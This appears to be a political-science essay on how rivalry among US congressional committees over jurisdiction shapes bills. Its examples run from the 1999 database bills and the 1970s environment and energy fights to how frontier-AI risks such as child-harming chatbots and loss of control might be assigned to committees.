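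De Figueiredo also analyzed which House members cosponsored the bills. About 17 percent of the House cosponsored Coble's bill and 4 percent, or 18 members, cosponsored Bliley's. Committee membership made a large difference:

- **Coble's bill.** Judiciary members were 33.5 percentage points more likely than the average member to cosponsor it, and Commerce members were 10.1 points less likely.
- **Bliley's bill.** Commerce members were 23.4 points more likely to cosponsor it. The only Judiciary member who did so, Rick Boucher, also sat on Commerce.

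Within Commerce, senior members were more likely to support Bliley's bill, and so were junior members who had won their last election easily. Both results fit the idea that members want jurisdiction they will be able to use, since a junior member in a safe seat can expect many years on the committee. They also fit simpler explanations. Chairs ask their committee colleagues for support, and legislators who prefer FTC enforcement to lawsuits may be drawn to Commerce.

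Universities opposed Coble's bill and supported Bliley's. As expected, members with more education jobs in their districts were less likely to cosponsor Coble's bill, but they were no more likely to cosponsor Bliley's. De Figueiredo takes this as a sign that Bliley's cosponsors were pursuing jurisdiction rather than their constituents' wishes. But Bliley's bill had only 18 cosponsors, so the analysis could easily have missed a real connection. He acknowledges that this is a poor test, and that the whole study tests moderation only weakly because the incumbent committee did not moderate its bill.

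Two committees wrote incompatible bills on one problem, and each chose an enforcer that it oversaw. The case does not show, however, that their rivalry prevented a law. The House had passed a nearly identical version of Coble's bill by voice vote in the previous Congress, when no other committee challenged it, and it still did not become law. In October 1999, Jeweler noted that nobody had yet introduced a database bill in the Senate. The rivalry may explain why Coble's bill did not reach the House floor a second time, but the bill would probably have failed later anyway.

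The outcome also suited Coble's opponents much better than his supporters, because with no new law, *Feist* still applied and companies could go on copying facts. Bliley's bill was useful to the opponents even if it never passed, since it gave members who disliked Coble's bill something else to support. The lobbyist on Coble's side thought this was the bill's purpose, and called the use of the FTC "pretty clever."

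### The arithmetic of several vetoes

Suppose each committee has a 60 percent chance of approving a bill and the committees decide independently. If all *n* committees must approve, the bill gets through with probability 0.6ⁿ. If any one committee can send the bill to the floor on its own, the bill fails only when every committee rejects it, so it gets through with probability 1 − 0.4ⁿ.

| Committees | All must approve | Any one is enough |
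| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 84% |
| 3 | 22% | 94% |
| 5 | 8% | 99% |

Adding committees can therefore make a bill much less or much more likely to reach the floor, depending on the rules. Both effects shrink when committees tend to agree, as chairs from the same party often do. If the committees always agreed, the chance would be 60 percent no matter how many were involved.

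A House bill with a primary committee falls between the columns. Because an additional committee can mostly only delay the bill, two committees seem closer to one veto than two, at least until the bill reaches the floor.

The right-hand column is closer to what happens when sponsors introduce separate versions of a bill for different committees. The imaginary testing bill could go to several chairs in different forms, and only one chair would need to support it. This improves the odds that a bill gets out of committee, but not that it becomes law. The database bills had two routes to the House floor, both open after October 8, 1999, and House leaders used neither.

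Other bills from the same Congress had very different histories, which House Report 106-1047 also records:

- **Encryption (H.R. 850).** Five committees approved the bill in 1999, four of them with their own amendments. The House never voted on it.
- **Pain relief (H.R. 2260).** Judiciary and Commerce reported the bill five days apart in October 1999. The House passed it the following week, 271 to 156, although it later died in the Senate.
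- **Medicare drug coverage (H.R. 4680).** Ways and Means reported the bill on June 27, 2000, and Commerce lost its turn the same day. The House passed it a day later, 217 to 214.
- **Lawsuits against drug dealers (H.R. 1042).** Commerce and Judiciary both ignored the bill. The House passed it anyway, by voice vote.

The encryption bill stalled after all five committees approved it, while the Medicare bill passed the House without any committee's approval. The obvious difference is whether party leaders wanted a vote. They clearly wanted one on the Medicare bill, and they got it even though a second committee had a strong claim to the bill. On the encryption bill, leaders were not willing to reconcile the different texts and schedule a vote.

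Chairs can also remove a veto themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, a chair often writes a letter giving up a committee's turn on a bill, on the understanding that this will not weaken the committee's claim to similar bills later. In 2000, for example, Commerce gave up its turn on a methamphetamine bill, and Judiciary's chair confirmed in writing that Commerce's jurisdiction was unaffected. These letters deal with the *J* in the model separately from the policy. A committee that can protect its jurisdiction with a letter has less reason to hold up a bill it does not otherwise mind.

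### Do bills sent to several committees pass less often?

*Multiple Referral and U.S. House Legislative Success in the 1990s* (Krutz and Cullison, 2008) tracks 2,649 House bills from 1991 to 1998 on agriculture, the environment, education, health care and telecommunications. About a third went to more than one committee.

| Stage reached, as a share of all bills | One committee | Several committees |
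| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearing | 13.3% | 16.5% |
| Reported by a committee | 10% | About 8% |
| Became law | 3.6% | 1.8% |

Bills sent to several committees got hearings more often, as expected when any one of the committees can hold one, but the increase was small. If two committees had each independently had a 13.3 percent chance of holding a hearing, about 25 percent of these bills would have received one. The increase may have been small because the other committees tend to wait and see whether the lead committee will act, according to earlier research that Krutz and Cullison cite.

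Bills sent to several committees were half as likely to become law as bills sent to one (about 16 of 892, compared with about 63 of 1,757). Much of the difference arose on the House floor. Krutz and Cullison accounted for the sponsor's party and seniority and for the number and party mix of cosponsors, and found that among bills a committee had reported, multiple referral lowered the chance of passing the House by about 33 percentage points. Once a bill had passed the House, it was about as likely to become law whether one committee or several had received it.

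The 1995 rule requiring a primary committee offers a rough test of whether bills fail more often when more committees can veto them. Before the rule, multiple referral made a bill that had received a hearing 26 percentage points less likely to emerge from committee. Krutz and Cullison found no significant difference afterward, as one would expect if the rule left one committee with a veto instead of several. But the penalty on the floor hardly changed, falling from 37 points to 33. Naming a primary committee seems to have helped bills get out of committee without settling the disagreements that surfaced later.

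It is only a rough test, because Republicans took control of the House in the same year and changed much else about how it worked. The floor estimate for the later period is also based on just 99 bills.

These figures probably overstate the harm that multiple referral does. A bill goes to several committees because it does several things, and such a bill is harder to pass however it is referred. Krutz and Cullison did not account for a bill's length, cost or controversy. They found that the number of committees explained no more than whether a bill was multiply referred at all. This is weak evidence against the idea that each additional committee acts as another veto, since 86 percent of the multiply referred bills went to only two or three committees.

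Counting bills also misses proposals that pass inside other bills. In 2000, the Agriculture and Commerce committees both reported a bill to guarantee loans for rural television service. The House passed it 375 to 37, and Congress enacted a modified version as part of a spending law. The original bill never became law, so a count like this one would probably record it as a failure.

None of this applies directly to the Senate, which sends fewer than 2 percent of its bills to more than one committee. Senators on other committees can bargain informally or offer amendments on the floor instead.

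### When rivalry moderates, multiplies or kills bills

Rivalry is most likely to moderate a bill when the first committee expects a challenge while it is still writing the bill, and the rival cares enough about the policy to accept a change in it instead of jurisdiction. A letter protecting the rival's claim to jurisdiction should make this easier. Support for this comes mainly from the model, since the one case de Figueiredo studied had the opposite result.

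Competing bills become more likely as jurisdiction becomes more valuable and referrals become easier to steer. A requirement to test frontier AI models meets both conditions. Sponsors can draft it for any of several committees, so *p* is high for each of them. *J* could also be large for a chair who expects AI to remain important, because jurisdiction brings a claim to later amendments. The model therefore predicts several bills rather than one compromise, and some sponsors may care more about which committee gets the bill than about its details.

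Competing bills are most likely to block each other when the committees report texts that cannot easily be combined, and when party leaders either have no favorite or do not want to overrule a chair. Opponents of regulation can then stop a strong AI bill without having the votes to defeat it, if they find another chair to introduce a weak one and the leadership declines to choose between them. A Speaker who wants a law can set short deadlines and have the Rules Committee decide which text reaches the floor.

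## How the description of a problem decides which committees take it up

Two committee chairs will fight over a bill only if both regard its subject as their business. That depends partly on issue framing, political scientists' term for how people describe a problem. When people describe pesticides as a way to protect crops, the subject belongs to the agriculture committees, but describing them as a cause of cancer gives members who work on health a reason to get involved.

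Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, build a general theory of policy change on this observation. A small group of officials, legislators and interest groups often controls policy on a subject for decades, an arrangement Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. The monopoly rests on rules about who may take part and on a favorable description of the subject that most people accept. As long as outsiders accept that description, the group can dismiss critics as uninformed, and policy changes slowly.

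A monopoly is vulnerable because most problems have more aspects than legislators can follow at once. A crisis or a determined opponent can draw attention to an aspect that legislators had ignored. They may then change sides because they give that aspect more weight, even if their views on each aspect stay the same. Committees with authority over the neglected aspect can take up the problem, and their hearings spread the new description, which attracts more committees.

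Expectations speed this up, because legislators have little time and prefer issues on which something might happen. Suppose a member values a bill's passage at 100 points and puts its chances at 5 percent. Working on it is then worth 5 points to her. If a scandal persuades her that colleagues are about to act, and she raises the chances to 30 percent, the same work is worth 30 points, even though her opinion of the bill has not changed. Baumgartner and Jones use this reasoning to explain why Congress may ignore a problem for years and then rush to deal with it.

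### Pesticides, from farm policy to public health

In 1957 officials at the Department of Agriculture persuaded the government that they could eradicate the fire ant, and aircraft sprayed insecticide over almost the entire South. People also hoped pesticides would end malaria and eliminate houseflies. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) describes how, twenty years later, the public associated pesticides with cancer and toxic waste.

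The Department of Agriculture both promoted pesticides and registered them for sale, and the agriculture committees oversaw it. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) described the same chemicals as a threat to wildlife and human health. In 1963 Carson testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Government Operations Committee, which could not rewrite pesticide law but could investigate how well federal agencies worked together. In 1970 President Nixon moved pesticide registration to the new Environmental Protection Agency.

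The agriculture committees nevertheless wrote most of the 1972 law that tightened pesticide rules. The Senate Commerce Committee also considered the bill and tried to let local governments regulate pesticides, but both agriculture committees opposed this, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier* (1991). The two Senate committees agreed on a text without Commerce's amendment, and the House Agriculture Committee still handles the pesticide statute.

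Within about a year, the new description changed which committees investigated pesticides, but ten years later other committees had gained only a share in writing the law. We would expect this from King's account of referral precedents, because a bill to amend a farm statute goes to the farm committees even when the debate is about cancer.

### Hearings without a bill

In *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993) followed a series of issues through committee hearings over time, whereas most earlier research had compared committees at a single moment. They found that particular committees did treat issues in a biased way, as scholars had long suspected of committees whose members choose their seats, but that new committees often claimed an issue once people had redefined it. A committee that looks captured by an industry may therefore lose control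 of the subject even if its members remain just as friendly to the industry.

*Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, 1995) proposed that committee chairs hold hearings without a bill to claim issues on which the parliamentarian would send any bill to another committee. An ambitious chair could use the freedom the rules allow in such hearings to prepare a claim to later bills, or to embarrass a rival committee into acting.

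Talbert and his coauthors studied every hearing about drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking from 1945 to 1986, and interviewed committee staff. The committees involved changed considerably over time, both in hearings on a bill and in hearings without one. Hearings without a bill were particularly important when chairs were redefining an issue or taking up another committee's subject.

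King left such hearings out of his count because they set no precedent. That is compatible with this finding if a hearing helps indirectly, for instance by convincing a member to draft a bill that suits the committee.

In May 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy and technology questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, though it had no bill to consider. In September, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its ranking member, Josh Hawley, proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a license from a new oversight body. Licensing companies seems closer to the Commerce Committee's work than to Judiciary's. Although the hearings gave the two senators a prominent role in the debate, they did not give Judiciary jurisdiction over a licensing bill.

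A committee with no legislative authority can also attract a lot of attention to an issue. House Democrats created a select committee on energy independence and global warming in 2007 and put Ed Markey in charge. Lewallen (2018) found in *Congressional Attention and Opportunity Structures* that Markey and the committee increased attention to these issues. To turn that attention into a bill, Markey needed his other post as chair of a subcommittee of Energy and Commerce, the committee that produced the climate bill the House passed in 2009.

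According to MacDonald (2023), hearings without bills at House Energy and Commerce have changed since the period Talbert and his coauthors studied. Since the late 1980s, they have dealt less with the conduct of federal agencies and more with policy itself. That should suit a chair who wants to explore a new problem, because no agency has to be at fault before the committee holds a hearing. MacDonald leaves open whether other committees have changed in the same way.

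Party polarization is a better reason for caution about applying the older studies to AI. Evans notes in *Congressional Committees* that committees tend to lose autonomy as the parties grow further apart, because members hand more control to party leaders. The parties were unusually close for much of the period from 1945 to 1986. A chair who redefines an issue today can still hold a hearing on it, but probably has less say over what happens next.

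### Measuring how clear a jurisdiction is

Researchers can measure how far one committee dominates a subject by counting hearings. Jones, Baumgartner and de la Mare (2005), in *The Supply of Information and the Size of Government*, explain that earlier work, including a study by Baumgartner, Jones and MacLeod in 2000, used the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. For one subject, the formula is

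clarity = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

where *s*₁ is the first committee's share of all hearings on the subject, *s*₂ is the second committee's share, and so on. The result is 1 if one committee holds every hearing. If *n* committees hold equal numbers, it is 1/*n*.

In an example with invented numbers, the House holds ten hearings on chatbots that harm children and ten on AI models that escape their developers' control.

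| Committee | Chatbots and children | Models escaping control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy and Commerce | 8 | 3 |
| Judiciary | 2 | 2 |
| Science | 0 | 2 |
| Armed Services | 0 | 2 |
| Homeland Security | 0 | 1 |
| **Clarity** | **0.68** | **0.22** |

The first score is 0.8² + 0.2², and the second is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1². Dividing 1 by each score gives the number of committees that would produce the same concentration if they shared the hearings equally. That number is about 1.5 for hearings on chatbots and children and about 4.5 for hearings on escaping models.

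The score depends heavily on how the researcher sorts hearings into subjects. Combining both columns into one subject called "AI" gives a clarity score of 0.37, which describes neither column well. If two subjects have equal numbers of hearings and each belongs entirely to a different committee, each scores 1, but the merged subject scores 0.5. Counting all AI hearings together will therefore make jurisdiction look unclear even if every AI problem has an obvious committee.

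Having few hearings can instead inflate the score. A subject with only one hearing always scores 1, and a subject with two can't score below 0.5, so a danger that Congress mostly ignores can appear to belong very clearly to one committee. The score also measures attention rather than authority, since it counts a select committee's hearing the same as a hearing on a bill.

Baumgartner, Jones and MacLeod found that committee jurisdictions had become less clear in the decades after the Second World War. Jones, Baumgartner and de la Mare tracked a related measure called entropy, which rises as hearings spread across more committees and subjects. Entropy distinguishes better than the Herfindahl index between cases where no committee dominates. On the hearings data, the two measures move in almost exactly opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.992.

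The entropy of committee jurisdictions grew during the 1960s and 1970s, when Congress held more and more hearings, and fell after about 1980. The number of hearings peaked at 2,246 in 1979. Growing social complexity cannot be the main cause of this pattern, because American society did not become simpler after 1980.

Jones and his coauthors see an advantage in overlap among committees. When the Agriculture Committee favors farm programs, other members learn little, because they expected it. A committee that rarely deals with farming is more likely to bring up something they had not considered. But the full chamber then has to sort through conflicting advice. In the invented example, five committees might teach the House a great deal about escaping models, from military uses to legal liability, but none of them would be responsible for combining those lessons into a bill.

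The same study concludes that increases in entropy lead to larger government, measured by federal employment and budgets. If that is right, attention from many committees could make AI regulation more likely. The evidence is suggestive at best, because entropy was high in the 1960s and 1970s, when Congress was also relatively liberal, and a liberal Congress might have held more varied hearings and created more programs anyway. The study's attempts to separate these causes gave different results depending on which other factors they included.

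### The closest precedent: biotechnology

Biotechnology is a closer comparison to frontier AI than pesticides are, because it was also a new technology that affected health, farming, research, patents and privacy all at once. Pesticides had powerful defenders before critics arrived. Frontier AI has never had a single committee in charge, so no committee needs to break another's monopoly before holding a hearing on it.

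In *Structure and Opportunity*, Sheingate (2006) studied 30 years of congressional attention to biotechnology and found that committees with broad jurisdictions were more active on it than committees with narrow ones. A 2005 conference version of the paper reports that breadth mattered most in biomedical research, including stem cells, cloning and access to genetic information.

This fits King's view that a committee's existing subjects matter more than its chair's ambition, and extends that view beyond the single committee he studied. It suggests that the two commerce committees should be especially active on AI, and that a committee with one main subject, such as House Administration, will mostly take up AI problems related to that subject.

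But Sheingate also found that the effect of breadth varied widely within biotechnology, and he concludes that attention depends on how well an issue fits the committees' existing subjects. "AI" is probably too large a category for predictions about committees, as it is for the clarity score, so predictions have to concern narrower problems, such as chatbots for children or chip exports.

Attention to biotechnology did not reliably produce laws either. Congress banned discrimination based on genetic information in 2008, 13 years after members first introduced such a bill. The House voted to ban human cloning in 2001 and again in 2003, and the Senate passed neither bill. Plenty of committees were interested in cloning, but senators could not agree on whether to ban it for medical research as well as for reproduction.

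### A harmed child and an escaping model

"A chatbot harmed a child" names a victim and a wrongdoer, and suggests remedies Congress already knows. The FTC could fine the company, parents could sue it, or prosecutors could charge its managers. Bills on fines would go to the commerce committees, and bills on lawsuits and criminal charges would go mostly to the judiciary committees. More than one committee can claim the problem, but members of each can quickly see what they would do about it.

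Opponents also have trouble offering a rival description. Baumgartner and Jones observed that nobody can respectably defend drug abuse or child abuse. Yet policy on them can still range from education and treatment to criminal punishment. Similarly, AI companies can hardly argue that harm to children is acceptable, so they have more reason to argue about the remedy, including age checks and whether a federal law should displace state laws on the same subject (preemption).

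The risk that a model may escape control has not yet harmed anyone, and people can reasonably describe it in several ways. Each description suggests a different remedy, and the remedy largely determines which committees a bill is referred to. The referrals below are predictions.

| Description | A remedy that follows from it | House committee | Senate committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An unsafe product | Tests before release, with FTC fines | Energy and Commerce | Commerce |
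| A threat to national security | Security rules for models that the military uses | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| An unsolved scientific problem | Research grants and voluntary NIST standards | Science | Commerce |
| A labor issue | Legal protection for employees who report dangerous models | Education and Workforce | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |

Research grants cost AI companies nothing, while mandatory tests could delay a product or stop its release. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could therefore benefit from describing loss of control as an interesting research problem, which is also how many scientists sincerely see it. Members of the Science Committee could then fund the research and feel that Congress had dealt with the matter.

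An actual incident would provide the victim that the problem now lacks, but committees still might not take up the general problem of models escaping. If a model escaped and emptied bank accounts, members would probably describe the event as fraud, and the financial committees would hold hearings on bank security. If it shut down a hospital's computers, they would describe it as a cyberattack. Either response could leave other models able to escape and cause different kinds of harm.

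Child safety and loss of control differ in more than how they are described, so comparing them is a weak test of framing. Parents can testify about children who have already been hurt, while the worst outcomes of losing control of AI are still predictions. Voters may care more about harm that has already happened, however well someone describes the predicted harm. Isolating the effect of a description would require two problems with similar harm and public support, only one of which fits a familiar remedy.

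### Did the description come first?

Critics can object that researchers infer framing after the fact. When a new committee takes up a problem, researchers can always find a new description that someone was using at the time and credit it with the change. If no committee acts, they can say that the description failed to catch on. A theory used this way can explain any outcome, so it cannot predict what committees will do.

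Crime policy shows how hard it is to determine why a problem gains attention. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, describe how the federal government did little about crime until around 1968, when it became heavily involved. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act that year, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings all surged together. Crime was also rising, and riots had broken out in many cities. According to the essay, nobody can say which of the three surges was the primary cause. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones also write that scholars poorly understand how a neglected aspect of a problem becomes prominent.

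The best way to test whether a problem's description affects which committees take it up is to record descriptions separately from committee activity and compare the dates. Baumgartner and Jones coded magazine and newspaper coverage as well as congressional hearings for their early case studies. They also collected data on the size of the underlying problem, which they called "reality checks." If coverage turns critical before new committees take up the problem, and the problem itself has barely changed, framing becomes a more plausible cause.

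Jones, Baumgartner and de la Mare compared the range of policy subjects in the *New York Times* with the range in congressional hearings over 41 years. A wider range of hearings predicted wider coverage the following year, with a coefficient of 0.32 and a standard error of 0.06. Wider coverage did not detectably predict a wider range of hearings (0.12, with a standard error of 0.16). So reporters seem to have followed Congress, at least in the variety of subjects. The test did not measure whether coverage was friendly or critical, and yearly data would miss a newspaper story that led to a hearing a month later. It is still limited evidence against a simple version of the theory in which the press redefines a problem and committees respond.

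Committee chairs may do much of the redefining themselves. This is a problem for the theory that descriptions decide which committees take up an issue, because a chair who already wants the issue can pick whichever description justifies taking it. Even so, a chair can only use a description that colleagues and the parliamentarian find believable. The chair of Armed Services can call an escaped AI model a military threat, but the chair of House Administration would struggle to make it a matter of election law. A problem's description probably explains which committees can claim it better than it explains which of them will choose to.

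## The fights over environmental and energy jurisdiction in the 1970s

"The environment" and "energy" were new names for collections of older subjects. Until the 1960s, most members of Congress treated smoke, sewage, dams, oil leases and reactors as separate problems for separate committees. Once people began to group these problems under the new names, members of about half the committees in Congress could claim part of the jurisdiction.

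Congress passed most of the country's main pollution laws between 1970 and 1976, when neither chamber had an environment committee. But it struggled for much of the decade to agree on an energy policy, and the House twice refused to create a committee that might have written one. Divided jurisdiction alone can't explain both outcomes.

### Jackson, Muskie and the National Environmental Policy Act

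In 1969 two Democratic senators were competing to lead on the environment. Henry Jackson of Washington chaired the Interior Committee, which handled public lands, national parks and many federal dams. Edmund Muskie of Maine chaired the Public Works Committee's subcommittee on air and water pollution. Both hoped to run for president. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Origins of the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2015), a key difference between their bills was which committee would hold authority.

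Jackson introduced his bill in February. Its original title, preserved in the Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1969), mentions only ecological research by the Secretary of the Interior and a new council on environmental quality. According to HistoryLink's *The Birth of NEPA*, the first version contained no real statement of policy. Because the bill dealt with the Interior Department's research, it naturally went to the Interior Committee.

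After a single day of hearings, Jackson rewrote the bill to require every federal agency to make a "finding" about the environmental effects of its major projects. The Senate passed this version in July on the consent calendar, which bypasses floor debate, as Time's *Legislation Policing the Polluters* reported. Whether or not Jackson planned it, the bill's narrow scope had secured its referral to the committee, which then sent a much broader version to the floor.

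Muskie objected that the bill let polluters judge themselves. He told the Senate that the Atomic Energy Commission and the Army Corps of Engineers had always put their main missions ahead of water quality. His subcommittee had heard more than 1,100 witnesses on pollution since 1963, and he had proposed his own Office of Environmental Quality in a water pollution bill. His objection was reasonable, but it also protected his subcommittee, and it is unclear from the debate which consideration mattered more to him.

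On October 8 the two senators presented a compromise, which the Congressional Record (1969) prints in full. Its main terms were:

- Agencies would write a "detailed statement" of a project's effects and the alternatives to it, instead of making a finding.
- They would first consult other agencies with relevant expertise, and would make the statement and the comments public.
- Existing duties to meet pollution standards, which came largely from laws that Public Works had written, would keep their full force.
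- The president's yearly environmental report would go to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it.
- Jackson's board of advisers and Muskie's Office of Environmental Quality would both exist.

The last two terms helped the committees more than the environment. Gordon Allott, the senior Republican on the Interior Committee, called the two offices an administrative "two-headed monster."

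In the House, John Dingell of Michigan sponsored a similar bill, which went through the Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee. The committee could claim jurisdiction because it handled wildlife. President Nixon signed the final act on January 1, 1970.

During the October debate, Jackson described jurisdiction much as King would 25 years later. Pollution control clearly belonged to Public Works, he said, but newer subjects had gone "by the force of precedent" to the committees that held hearings on them. He cited a count that found eight of the Senate's 16 standing committees and 11 of the House's 21 had broad jurisdiction over the environment. To coordinate them, he proposed a joint committee that would have members from both chambers but could not report bills.

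Jackson had earlier been less keen on a joint committee. In July 1968 he helped organize an informal House-Senate meeting on environmental policy. Its stated aim, according to the U.S. Congress's *Congress White Paper*, was to avoid the usual limits of committee jurisdiction. Daniels, Follett and Salzman (2021) report in *Reconsidering NEPA* that he agreed to the meeting partly because it might reduce the pressure for a joint committee, which Muskie then wanted but Congress never created.

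### Whether the rivalry helped

Daniels and colleagues argue that without the rivalry the act would have been "a forgettable administrative nudge." Using interviews and unpublished documents, they conclude that the crucial words behind the environmental impact statement, "detailed statement," came from Public Works after Muskie intervened. The usual history credits Jackson and his adviser Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist, with inventing the impact statement.

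The words became important in 1971, when a federal appeals court decided *Calvert Cliffs*, a case about licenses for nuclear reactors. The court held that agencies must show on the record that they have weighed environmental effects, in enough detail for outsiders to judge for themselves. The act has since produced more lawsuits than all other environmental laws combined, although courts require agencies to study the damage but not to avoid it.

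I would not be surprised if a court willing to enforce a "detailed statement" had enforced a "finding" as well.

Jackson told the Senate that the changes left the substance of these requirements "relatively unchanged." Muskie's contribution was more likely the duty to consult other agencies and publish their comments, because it gave outsiders evidence to use in a lawsuit.

Few people in Washington understood the act when Congress passed it. Nixon's aides thought it was a policy statement, and a congressional aide later said that members would have rejected it if they had known what it would do. Committee rivalry may strengthen a bill most easily when the people it will constrain are not paying attention. AI companies follow frontier AI bills closely, so a sponsor today can't count on their inattention.

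The episode fits de Figueiredo's model in one respect. Jackson moved his bill toward the position of his rival, Muskie. Muskie wanted tighter control of federal agencies, so the bill became stricter. Unlike the two sides in the database fight of 1999, both senators wanted a law, and they could combine their texts.

Committee rivalry did less to shape the pollution laws of the next few years. Each law dealt with a fairly distinct problem, so one committee in each chamber could take the lead.

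| Law | House committee | Senate committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean Air Act amendments, 1970 | Interstate and Foreign Commerce | Public Works |
| Clean Water Act, 1972 | Public Works | Public Works |
| Endangered Species Act, 1973 | Merchant Marine and Fisheries | Commerce |
| Safe Drinking Water Act, 1974 | Interstate and Foreign Commerce | Commerce |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | Interstate and Foreign Commerce | Commerce |

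No single committee had jurisdiction over the environment as a whole, but most individual environmental issues were assigned to one. A clean air bill, for example, did not need the approval of the House members who handled clean water.

The committees divided oversight in a similar way. The Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs held the hearing on nominees to the new Council on Environmental Quality, and Muskie sat in. The Senate Committee on Public Works held the hearing on the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency, and its *Nomination of William D. Ruckelshaus* (1970) lists Jackson and Allott among the visitors.

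These laws also had strong support from the public and both parties. E&E News' *Q&A* with Thomas Jorling, who helped write the clean air and water acts, suggests that the mood on the Public Works Committee was bipartisan too. Jorling called himself a progressive, yet the committee's senior Republican, John Sherman Cooper, recruited him as the Republicans' lead counsel.

### The Bolling plan and its replacement

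Energy was harder to divide among committees. Burning more coal would reduce the need for imported oil but pollute the air, and price controls would protect consumers but discourage drilling. So members who handled one part of the problem had good reason to care about the other parts.

In January 1973 the House voted 282 to 91 to create a select committee, under Richard Bolling of Missouri, to redesign its committee system. Schneider, Davis and Palmer (2003), in *Reorganization of the House of Representatives*, describe the draft the committee released that December, two months after the Arab oil embargo began. The draft would have changed the jurisdiction of 16 of the 21 standing committees. It would have turned Interior into a Committee on Energy and Environment and given it subjects from seven other committees, including air pollution and energy regulation from Commerce, water pollution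 from Public Works and energy taxes from Ways and Means.

Bolling's committee unanimously approved a revised plan in March 1974. In May the House Democrats voted by secret ballot to send it to a party committee led by Julia Butler Hansen of Washington. Her committee wrote a milder version that left most jurisdictions unchanged. On October 8 the House voted 203 to 165 to replace Bolling's plan with Hansen's, then passed it 359 to 7. Hansen's substitute would have failed if 19 of its supporters had switched sides.

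Committee chairs who stood to lose jurisdiction opposed Bolling's plan, and environmental groups opposed it on policy grounds. The League of Conservation Voters' *1974 Scorecard Vote* (1974) counted a vote for Hansen's version as the pro-environment position. The League argued that energy companies could dominate environmental policy more easily if they had to control only one committee. It also liked a provision in that version that let the Interior Committee oversee civilian nuclear power.

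### The Senate's reorganization and Carter's energy plan

The Senate reorganized its committees in February 1977, after a study by a temporary committee under Adlai Stevenson III. Interior became the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, still chaired by Jackson. Public Works became Environment and Public Works, where Muskie kept his subcommittee on pollution. The Senate thus gave energy and the environment separate committees, although Bolling had wanted one committee to handle both. Energy taxes stayed with the Finance Committee.

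The House had no equivalent energy committee. Voteview's *96th Congress > House > Vote 554* summarizes a later bill to speed up energy projects. The bill would have created a board that reported to one Senate committee and three House committees.

President Jimmy Carter sent Congress his energy plan in April 1977. It combined fuel taxes, price controls on natural gas, conservation measures and rules to move industry from oil to coal. The Speaker, Tip O'Neill, used a power that the 1974 reforms had given his office and, with the House's approval, set up a temporary committee to coordinate the work. The Congressional Research Service's *House Ad Hoc Select Committees with Legislative Authority* explains how it worked:

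1. On May 2, O'Neill referred the bill to five standing committees, with a deadline of July 13.
2. Four of them reported it. The Banking Committee reported a separate bill and lost its turn on Carter's.
3. On July 20 the temporary committee's chair, Thomas Ashley, introduced a new bill that combined the standing committees' changes.
4. The temporary committee went through the new bill in three days. It could not rewrite the standing committees' text, but it could recommend amendments for the full House to vote on.
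5. The House passed the bill on August 5 by 244 to 177.

The whole process took 95 days. O'Neill chose 27 Democrats and 13 Republicans for the temporary committee, and 30 of the 40 came from four committees with a stake in energy. The Democrats met privately before each session to decide which amendments to accept. The standing committees kept their jurisdiction, and O'Neill got deadlines and a single bill.

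The Senate split the plan into five bills. The Finance Committee rejected most of Carter's taxes, and two Democrats, James Abourezk and Howard Metzenbaum, led a filibuster against lifting price controls on natural gas. Negotiators from the two chambers then took about a year to settle the gas issue. The House agreed, 207 to 206, to hold a single vote on the whole package, then cleared all five bills on October 15, 1978. Congressional Quarterly called what survived the "remnants" of Carter's proposal.

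Carter's plan thus did better in the House, where energy jurisdiction was scattered, than in the Senate, which had just created an energy committee. This is weak evidence against consolidation, because the Senate's committee did not control taxes and no committee can prevent a filibuster. But it suggests that a determined Speaker can make up for divided jurisdiction.

O'Neill's committee had a less famous predecessor, a temporary committee on offshore oil and gas that the House created in 1975 because at least six standing committees had some claim to the subject. Its first bill passed the House but died in 1976, when members sent the version negotiated with the Senate back for more work. The House revived the committee in the next Congress, and its second bill became law in 1978.

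### The 1980 vote on an energy committee

In March 1979 the House voted 208 to 200 to create another select committee on its committee system, chaired by Jerry Patterson of California. Time's *How the House beat a bid to create a single energy committee* reported that 83 House committees and subcommittees then claimed some part of energy policy. That number overstates the obstacles to any one bill, because most of them were subcommittees. O'Neill had sent Carter's energy plan to only five full committees.

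Patterson's committee proposed a new Energy Committee that would take subjects from Commerce, Interior and Public Works. House leaders supported it. Dingell, who now chaired the Commerce subcommittee on energy and power, opposed it because the new committee would absorb his subcommittee. Morris Udall of Arizona, who chaired Interior's subcommittee on energy and the environment, feared losing control of nuclear safety. The two men disagreed about energy policy, and their committees had produced rival energy plans the year before, but they worked together to stop Patterson's proposal.

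Patterson's opponents backed a substitute by Jonathan Bingham of New York, which added "Energy" to the Commerce Committee's name and confirmed its leading role. They also warned other chairs that their committees might be the next to lose jurisdiction. Nineteen of the 22 standing committee chairs voted against Patterson.

On March 25, 1980, the House adopted Bingham's substitute by 300 to 111. The 274 to 134 vote that Schneider and colleagues report appears to be the vote on the resolution as amended. They date it to 1979, but Patterson's committee was only five days old on March 25 of that year.

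The same month, the Senate gave final approval to a tax on oil companies' windfall profits, which officials expected to raise $227.3 billion over ten years. That bill also took a year of argument, but Congress could pass a major energy law when one committee in each chamber had undisputed authority over it, as House Ways and Means and Senate Finance did here.

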